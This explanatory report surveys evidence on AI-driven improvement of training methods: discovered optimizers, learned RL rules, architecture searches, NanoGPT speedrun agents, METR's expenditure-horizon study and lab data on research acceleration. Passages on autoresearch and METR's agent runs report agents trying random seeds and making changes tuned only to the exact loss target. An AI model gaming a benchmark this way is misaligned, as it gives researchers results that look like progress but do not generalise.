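Suppose m is 0.02, g is −0.1, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. The mixture is 0.018 − 0.010, or 0.008, so u is +1 and the parameter falls by η (leaving out weight decay). The new m is 0.0188. If the mixture had been 8, the step would have been the same size. Lion always takes a step of size η, whereas AdamW takes smaller steps when recent gradients point in different directions.

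Lion needs less memory because it stores one average per parameter instead of two. For one image model, it cut the number of chips needed from 16 to 8. Training steps were also usually 2 to 15 percent faster.

### How Lion fared in later tests

Chen and colleagues reported large savings in training computation for images, but not for language models trained on a lot of text:

| Task | Compute-equivalent gain reported for Lion |
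|---|---|
| Pretraining for image recognition | 3 to 5 |
| Generating images with a diffusion model | 2.3 |
| Language models on small datasets | 1.5 to 2 |
| Language models on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens | None in loss |

The last row covers models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Lion did score slightly higher on benchmarks. For the largest model, the average over 21 language-understanding tasks was 61.7 with Lion, against 61.3. But Chen and colleagues consider the loss arguably more reliable than benchmark scores. They suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the dataset is huge and of high quality, as it is for leading language models.

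Lion showed no clear advantage on language in a later comparison. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one separately. Lion sometimes needed less training than AdamW and at most about 5 percent more, but it fell further behind as the models grew.

Wen and colleagues think many of the speedups claimed for new optimizers come from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large as the gain claimed for many of the new optimizers. Using the same settings for every optimizer is also unfair, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

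People designed the fastest optimizers in the comparison, including Muon, which adjust a layer's parameters together as a matrix instead of one at a time. Their advantage over AdamW shrank with model size, from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, although it grew when a model of a given size trained on more text. A fitted curve predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters. That may well be wrong, since Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Still, the measured trend with model size is the opposite of the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, and a lab that chose its optimizer in small runs would overestimate its advantage in large ones.

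Lion's search could not have found these matrix methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their programs lacked the functions needed to build advanced methods of this type, and that their search favoured optimizers similar to existing ones. A separate evolutionary search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at an update based on signs. It scored candidates in runs of only 500 steps, so its result is weak evidence of how the update would perform over millions.

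Google uses Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements, and MosaicML used it to train MPT-7B, a language model released in 2023. For large language models, there is evidence that Lion reduces memory use and makes each training step slightly faster, but not that it reliably improves learning.

### Training a network to be the optimizer

Lion is a formula that fits on a few lines. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a neural network, which takes in gradients and other information and outputs the change to each parameter:

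$$w \leftarrow w - U(g, \ldots;\, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of the optimizer network U, which also need training. The trainer makes small random changes to θ, uses each version of the optimizer to train a model from start to finish, and compares the final losses. It then moves θ towards the versions that gave lower losses. One update to θ therefore requires many complete training runs.

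The largest attempt is Google's VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), a learned optimizer trained on a wide range of small tasks. The network that updates each parameter has only four units in each hidden layer, because it must run for every parameter at every step. A larger network runs once for each block of parameters and sets the small network's weights. It also receives the training loss and how much of the run remains, and from these VeLO learned to raise and lower its step size without a preset schedule.

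Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months, using up to 4,000 chips over four weeks. If VeLO halved the compute needed for each run, it would save as much compute as its own training used after being applied to runs that would otherwise have taken 8,000 TPU-months in total. A large company could reach that total quickly, but only if VeLO worked on large models.

On 83 small test tasks, VeLO trained models faster than Adam, a close relative of AdamW, even after Metz and colleagues had tuned Adam's learning rate for each task. VeLO was more than 4 times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent. On over 85 percent of the tasks, a single untuned run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of another Adam variant.

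VeLO did worse on tasks unlike those it had trained on:

- Above about 500 million parameters, it fell behind ordinary optimizers. On a language model with eight billion parameters it was unstable, and lost to an untuned optimizer that used a quarter as much text per step.
- Its performance got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest it had trained on. Training Llama 3 70B took nearly four million.
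- In one reinforcement-learning test, it had to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the robot learned only to stand still.

Outside researchers found VeLO less impressive even on medium-sized tasks. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared it with five standard optimizers at their default settings on four tasks from an industry benchmark. They scored how quickly each optimizer reached a target, with 1 meaning fastest on every task. When the target was performance on the training data, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. When it was performance on new data, VeLO came first with 0.71, and Adam scored 0.24. They suspect that VeLO came first on new data partly because it fitted the training data less closely, which helps when a model would otherwise memorise its examples.

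They also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to tell it how long the run will be. On one task, it reached the training target only when they understated the length by a quarter, and on another, only when they gave the true length.

VeLO thus improved compute efficiency on small tasks but reduced it on large ones. A learned optimizer trained on larger models might do better, but it would need a great many practice runs, each requiring more compute.

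### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

An optimizer determines how parameters change once the training objective is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the objective can also be improved. An agent that plays a game usually learns to predict quantities such as the total reward it can expect from its current position. A rule then uses these predictions and the rewards that follow to determine which actions to make more likely. People designed the usual rules over decades.

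Searching for such a rule the way Google searched for Lion would take a lot of computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that Lion's search had to evaluate about 30,000 programs in a single run, and that in reinforcement learning each evaluation usually requires simulating an environment. Google DeepMind instead trained a neural network to serve as the rule. In an early version, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained a rule entirely in toy environments, and agents that used it could also learn Atari games to some extent.

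The much larger successor is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described in *Nature*. Each agent makes some extra predictions that have no meaning at first. A meta-network shared by all the agents defines the loss used to train both these predictions and the agent's choice of actions. The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. DeepMind ran many agents in different games, calculated how a small change to the meta-network would affect their scores, and adjusted it to raise them. Over time, the extra predictions came to carry information about upcoming events such as large rewards.

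DeepMind trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. It then used the finished rule to train new agents in two other collections, ProcGen (16 environments) and DMLab-30 (30 environments). DeepMind trained a second version, Disco103, on all 103 environments.

| Environments | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | Used for discovery | Used for discovery |
| ProcGen and DMLab-30 | New | Used for discovery |
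| Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban | New | New |

According to the 2025 DiscoRL team, the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, including some not used in the search. Using more environments, and more varied ones, in the search produced better rules. The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in the search. Researchers have since begun to test Disco103 in other settings, such as the cooperative tasks in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), where an agent's situation keeps changing because its teammate is also learning.

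Discovering Disco57 took about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or 34 billion in total, according to *GREMLIN* (2026). At 15 decisions a second, a common rate for Atari agents, the total is about 72 years of play. *GREMLIN* describes a similar search with 225 million steps, which was possible because its agents receive a few numbers about each situation instead of images.

DiscoRL beat the older rules with the same amount of play, which suggests a compute-efficiency gain but does not establish a capability-ceiling gain. Its advantage has held up in larger agents, but only in games and simulated worlds. Developers of reasoning models still rely on human-designed rules, such as GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A language model's attempts can run to tens of thousands of tokens with a single reward at the end, so a rule learned from video games may not suit them.

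Language models can also write such rules as ordinary programs. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find learning methods for games with hidden information. Some of them beat the best existing methods.

### Architectures found by search

The architecture search behind *Primer* (2021) produced a modified Transformer that needed less than half the computation to reach the same quality. Most of the modifications did not help reliably in other code. The two that helped most consistently are simple. One squares the output of ReLU, a function inside each layer that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With this change, −2 still becomes 0, but 3 becomes 9. The other mixes each token's queries, keys and values with those of its neighbours before the model compares them.

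NVIDIA used squared ReLU in Nemotron-4 340B, a large language model it released in 2024. But the original saving may not have held at that size, since Gundlach and colleagues found that separate gains tend to shrink when combined.

Newer searches let a language model propose the design. The best-known example is ASI-Arch, described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It searched for better forms of linear attention, in which computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. One part of ASI-Arch reads summaries of earlier experiments, proposes a design and writes the code. A second part trains the model and fixes errors, and a third analyses the results for the next round. All three parts used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 models.

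The search started from a human design called DeltaNet and narrowed the candidates in stages:

| Stage | Model size | Training tokens | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

Xu and colleagues describe 105 of the designs in the first check as state of the art. The project took about 20,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour. In the final check, the best design averaged 52.0 percent across 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0 percent for DeltaNet and 51.4 percent for Mamba2, a strong human-made design.

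The first version of the study, in July 2025, compared the result to AlphaGo's most famous move and called the system a demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. Critics replied that the designs all performed about equally well, so the best ones might have scored highest by chance. They also said that a language model's rating of each design made up a third of its score during the search, which could reward designs that only sounded good. A 2026 revision has a plainer title and adds more tests, including two repeats of a shorter search that progressed similarly.

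The revised results still give reasons for doubt. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.5 points on the eight benchmarks used during the search, but by only 0.25 points on six new ones. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points below it in the same test. Yet Alibaba chose Gated DeltaNet for three quarters of the attention layers in its Qwen3-Next model, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Differences of less than a point between models this small are therefore a poor guide to what works in a large model.

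The evidence for a small real gain is better. The best design's perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 17.0 to 15.8, and the rules the system drew from its winning designs also improved three other kinds of model, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. But all five finalists trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and used more memory. To save any time, they would have to learn the same amount from 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens. Better kernels might narrow the speed gap.

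The final check used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per design, and training Llama 3 70B took more than 50,000 times as much. At most, ASI-Arch has found a modest compute-efficiency gain that comes with lower throughput, and nobody has shown that the gain holds at the scale of leading models.

The ideas were mostly familiar too. A language model traced about half of the components to published research and classified 10 percent as original ideas. In the 105 successful designs, it classified under 7 percent of components as original.

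### Did a discovery improve the search that found it?

A feedback loop also depends on what proposed the changes, because a discovery can strengthen the search only if it improves the system doing the searching.

| Discovery | What proposed the changes | Did the gain hold in larger models? | Reported use in large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Random edits | In images, yes; in language, no | MPT-7B |
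| VeLO | Random changes to a network | No, above about 500 million parameters | None |
| DiscoRL | Gradients through the agents' learning | Yes, in game-playing agents | None |
| Primer | An evolutionary search | Not known | Squared ReLU |
| ASI-Arch | Language models | Not tested above 1.3 billion parameters | None |

Lion can't do much to improve the search that found it. A better optimizer would train the small test models a little faster, but it wouldn't make the next random edit any more likely to be good.

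DiscoRL comes closer to a loop. During discovery, the agents learn with the current rule, so a better rule produces more skilled agents, whose experience helps to improve the rule further. However, the method that searches for better rules by adjusting the meta-network stays the same throughout. VeLO's practice tasks included training other learned optimizers, so a learned optimizer could in principle help to train its successor, though it would have to handle much longer runs than VeLO can.

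ASI-Arch has the most direct route to a self-improvement loop, because a better architecture could make a better language model, which could then propose better architectures. AI can already do some of the work people did in the original search. People chose about 100 papers for the system to draw on, and when GPT-5.5 prepared this material instead, a shorter search did about as well. But o3 and GPT-4.1 stayed the same while they searched, and the designs they found went into models far too small to do research. To complete the loop, a lab would have to train a leading language model with one of the new designs and use that model to run the next search.

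## What do AI agents find when they try to improve training?

People wrote the search procedures that produced Lion and DiscoRL, and decided in advance which parts of the method could change. An AI agent has more freedom because it is a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the results. A researcher can give it a whole training program and let it decide what to try. A public competition shows what agents find this way, and how their discoveries compare with those of people working on the same program.

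### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun race to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text. They all use eight NVIDIA H100 chips, but they may change the architecture, the optimizer, the kernels and almost everything else. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

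A METR researcher sorted the speedrun records, with Claude's help, by how original each idea was and where it came from. Most of the speedup took little originality. Shallow changes, such as updating a library, and moderate ones, which took some expertise, together account for a 21-fold speedup. Copied ideas from papers or software gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas that originated in the speedrun 1.6. Early contributors were mostly catching up with published research. After January 2025, a third of the records used new ideas.

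How original a change is does not determine whether it speeds up computation or improves learning. One contributor saved 4.8 percent of the training time by lowering a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15, which changed how the model learned but required no new idea. FlashAttention was a much deeper idea, but it only increases throughput.

Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an AI system and a human. The time savings below come from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), which lists every record since January 2025.

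| AI system | What it changed | Time saved | Main kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Communication between chips, and the connections that skip layers | 1.2% | Mixed |
| Locus | Merged two steps of the loss calculation into one kernel | 0.9% | Throughput |
| Aster | How kernels read and write memory | 0.5% | Throughput |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter passages early in training | 1.3% | Learning |

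Together, the four records cut the training time by 3.8 percent. Station also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, and none used a new idea. But it warned that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since many recent human records look similar. The AI developers also did not publish how many attempts failed, how much computation the agents used, or how closely the human partners directed them.

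### A human discovery: Muon

The best-known idea from the speedrun is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan, the competition's founder, and his collaborators introduced in October 2024. It cut the training time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

Muon adjusts a layer's parameters together, using a matrix M of their averaged gradients. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In M, a few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. A step proportional to M would mostly follow those few and neglect weaker directions that may also help the model. Muon keeps the directions but sets all their strengths to roughly 1.

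Calculating the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut called Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simplest form, it scales M down to get a starting matrix X, then repeats

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^{\mathsf{T}}X$$

Each round leaves the directions unchanged and turns a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Suppose X has one direction with strength 0.9 and another with 0.1. After one round the strengths are 0.99 and 0.15. After four they are 1.00 and 0.47, and after eight both are within 0.2 percent of 1. Muon uses a longer formula that gets close enough in about five rounds. The method needs only matrix multiplication and addition, which chips do quickly.

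Muon improves compute efficiency because a model trained with it reaches the same loss in fewer steps. People found it on a model with 124 million parameters, and developers have since used it or a variant to train models thousands of times larger. Besides Kimi K2, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters. It is unclear how much compute Muon saves at that size, because Wen and colleagues found that its advantage shrank as models grew.

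### Fewer operations or faster ones?

Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments comparing LSTMs and Transformers, estimated how many FLOP each record run in the speedrun used. Almost the whole speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Everything else, including faster kernels, contributed a factor of only about 1.1, even though the speedrun rewards any saving in time. The figures are approximate because he used AI models to extract them from training logs.

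The starting program partly explains the result. It dates from 2024 and already had FlashAttention and other fast kernels, so contributors had less throughput left to gain. To include gains made before 2024, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 that Andrej Karpathy spent to reproduce it in 2024. Chips had become about ten times cheaper per FLOP, and Karpathy needed about a third as many FLOP. Together, these changes would reduce the original cost to about $1,400 to $1,700, which leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for better use of the chips. Gundlach warns that if the prices or the original training time are wrong, the gain from better chip use could be much larger or almost zero.

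Parker Whitfill also estimated progress since GPT-2 and found a larger role for throughput. He puts the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707-fold, including the switch to 16-bit arithmetic, while Gundlach's total is about 75-fold. Their estimates agree fairly well on the FLOP required, which fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That is a 27- to 41-fold reduction over seven years, which leaves a factor of roughly 17 to 26 in Whitfill's total for everything else.

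Both estimates are for one small model, so they do not show how fast throughput has improved at leading labs. Methods that work in the speedrun also may not help with larger models. Gundlach found no speedrun method whose advantage clearly grew with scale, and Jordan has said that some of the methods probably won't work in larger models.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that lets an agent run its own experiments on a small language model. The agent edits the training code, trains for about five minutes on one H100, and keeps the change if the loss is lower. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that worked together. Those 20 changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent, or roughly 0.6 percent per change.

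The useful changes included new values for AdamW's constants and an extra multiplier in the attention calculation. These changes gave small compute-efficiency gains, so agents find improvements in learning as well as speed. The agent also tried different random seeds, which set the starting parameters. A lucky seed can lower the loss in one experiment without improving the method.

Karpathy had tuned the same program by hand and missed these improvements. He considered them real, but said they were not ground-breaking research and that the agents seemed "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

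### What does $10,000 of agent research buy?

Autoresearch shows what an agent can find but not how much human work the agent replaces. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and people would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people only on smaller budgets.

METR first estimated how much human labor it takes to speed up training. Two of the speedrun's most successful contributors reported spending 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per percentage point. After combining this with other estimates, METR settled on 16 hours per point, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the time was spent on ideas that failed.

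METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments typically took up 70 to 90 percent of the money.

Random variation made some results look better than they were. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the original when METR retested them. Their horizons were therefore zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

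| Model | Time saved after retesting | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed only $1,000 for each percentage point, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. METR also thinks its agents ran more experiments than necessary.

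The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted roughly 70 percent of them. Among the best changes, GPT-5.5 made its program load data faster, and Opus 4.8 moved more of the training steps to the final stage and needed about 60 fewer in total. He rejected changes that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28. He described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models.

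METR had to discard an earlier set of runs that started from a November 2024 record, because Claude Opus 4.7 had learned about later records during its training. The model said it would apply "known speedrun improvements". An agent that starts from an old program can therefore seem to discover improvements that it is only remembering.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Each apple is a possible improvement. The share of apples left on the tree is

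$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here λ is the share that the agent can reach, and x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent. The rates r_H and r_A measure how quickly people and the agent find the remaining apples within their reach. People can reach the whole tree, so spending on them reduces both terms, while spending on the agent reduces only the first.

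Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and the agent can reach 30 of them. Each additional $1,000 lets the agent find half of the remaining improvements within its reach, or lets people find 5 percent of all remaining improvements.

| Amount spent | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 22.5 | 10 |
| $4,000 | 28 | 19 |
| $8,000 | 30 | 34 |
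| $16,000 | 30 | 56 |

The agent is far ahead at first, but people catch up at about $6,900 of spending, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A lab that could use both would spend about $2,400 on the agent and then switch to people, because from that point a dollar spent on people buys more progress than another dollar spent on the agent. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work on a given program, but running the same agent again would add little.

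Now suppose the next generation of agents can reach 50 of the 100 improvements. If the old agent has already found its 30, the new one finds 10 of the other 20 with its first $1,000, 5 with the next $1,000, and so on. Progress jumps with each new generation and then slows. At a real lab, progress would look smoother, because new models arrive often and people keep finding ideas that give the agents more to work on.

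For a feedback loop, the improvements also have to make the next agent better. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the loop sustains itself without human help if

$$f(\lambda)\,\beta > 1$$

where f(λ) is how densely apples grow at the top of the agent's reach, and β is how much each apple extends the reach of the next agent. Suppose a new agent reaches 10 points higher up the tree than the last one. If it finds 15 improvements there, and each adds 0.8 points to the next agent's reach, the next rise is 12 points and the one after is 14.4. If it finds only 10, the rises shrink to 8 points, then 6.4, and all of them together, including the first 10, never exceed 50.

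A self-improvement loop could therefore run on shallow discoveries alone, if there are enough of them and each generation of AI can find new ones. Kernel optimization is a poor source of such discoveries because its total possible gain is small. Small improvements to learning algorithms might take longer to run out, but nobody has measured how common they are.

The model leaves out the help agents give human researchers and the computation experiments need. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that relatively few easy improvements are available in pretraining, where tests are expensive. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and the programs that organise an AI model's work.

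### Stronger agents on the same problem

Agents have improved quickly at this kind of work. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents one speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next. The agents struggled even when given detailed descriptions of the improvement.

By August 2026, agents were recovering most of the improvement people had made on one version of the speedrun. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on the competition's optimizer track. Lower scores are better. The score is presumably the number of training steps, so a faster kernel would not improve it. The agents started from a score of 3,290, and the human record was 2,600.

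| Model | Days | Experiments | Best score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 185 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | 963 | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 427 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 292 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 | 811 | 2,726 | 82% |

Fable 5 reduced the number of steps by 17 percent, a much larger gain than any agent made in METR's July runs. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments but closed less than half as much of the gap, so the choice of experiments seems to matter more than their number. The results fit the apple-picking model fairly well. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and an average of 37 a day after that, though it was still making progress after a week.

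However, no agent beat the human record, and it was already clear from the 2,600 steps that large improvements were possible. Some of the agents may have known ideas from earlier records, as Opus 4.7 did. METR noted in July that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed whether it trains its models on the speedrun itself. The scores also measure how far an agent got rather than how original its changes were.

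On the main track, changes including eight-bit arithmetic, a new set of optimizers and a shallower model cut the record from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. In October 2026 Herman Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds, a larger improvement than all the records since January 2025 combined. He used the idle processors next to the H100 chips to build a table, from 37 billion tokens of text, of which tokens usually follow each short sequence. During training, the program looks up the latest sequence and gives the model the most common continuations as hints, and the model learns how much weight to give them.

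The hints change how the model learns rather than how fast the chips run. They help most with text that has appeared before. On some passages from well-known books, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 1 to 3 percent without hints (a loss of 3.4 to 4.6) and 83 to 97 percent with them. But a model can reach the target loss by looking up familiar text without being more capable, so only other tests could show whether the method is useful outside the speedrun.

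METR's agents had worked on the same competition three months earlier without finding anything as large. One comparison proves little, but it fits the view that people still find ideas that agents miss.

### Inside the labs

The labs let their researchers use more AI than the public tests allow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the daily figure for the heaviest users at $23,000, more than twice what METR allowed an agent for five days.

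OpenAI also estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% |

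As the last figure shows, agents do not find all work on speed easy. Unlike a single kernel, code that serves a model to users has to work with many other systems. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It also expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent activity.

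METR has found a similar split between work that a computer can score and work that takes judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

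People also work faster with newer models than with older ones. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because the study compares two AI models, it does not show how much faster either makes people than working without AI. It also tested only improvements in running time, which are easy to check.

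The strongest evidence of a wider effect comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This suggests stronger feedback than the earlier calibration, in which each capability point raised research effort by 9 percent, short of the necessary 15 percent.

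In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. A twofold speedup makes a severe shortage of computation for experiments less likely at present, but a shortage could still develop later, or progress could still depend on methods that need larger training runs. Some of the recent speedup may have come from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for both people and AI.

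### What the labs have not published

The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does not show whether Anthropic's AI found faster kernels, better learning methods or both. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks, saying that the information could help other AI developers. METR had seen data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation used for each, so some of the figures needed to separate the two kinds of gain probably exist.

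Secrecy biases the public evidence. A lab has good reason to announce that AI tuned a kernel for its own chips, since a competitor with other chips can't easily copy the kernel. A learning method that works at large scale would help every competitor, so a lab would probably keep it secret. The public record may therefore understate the depth of AI discoveries. It may also overstate how productive agents are, because developers rarely publish failed attempts.

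Public evidence up to December 2026 suggests that agents have moved well beyond the 1 percent gains of the spring and can now substantially improve how small models learn. Muon, a learning method that people discovered, has improved a leading language model, but no lab appears to have published a method that an agent discovered by itself and that did the same. To show that an agent had done this, a lab would need to report who or what proposed the idea, how many FLOP it saved at full scale, and how many other ideas had failed.
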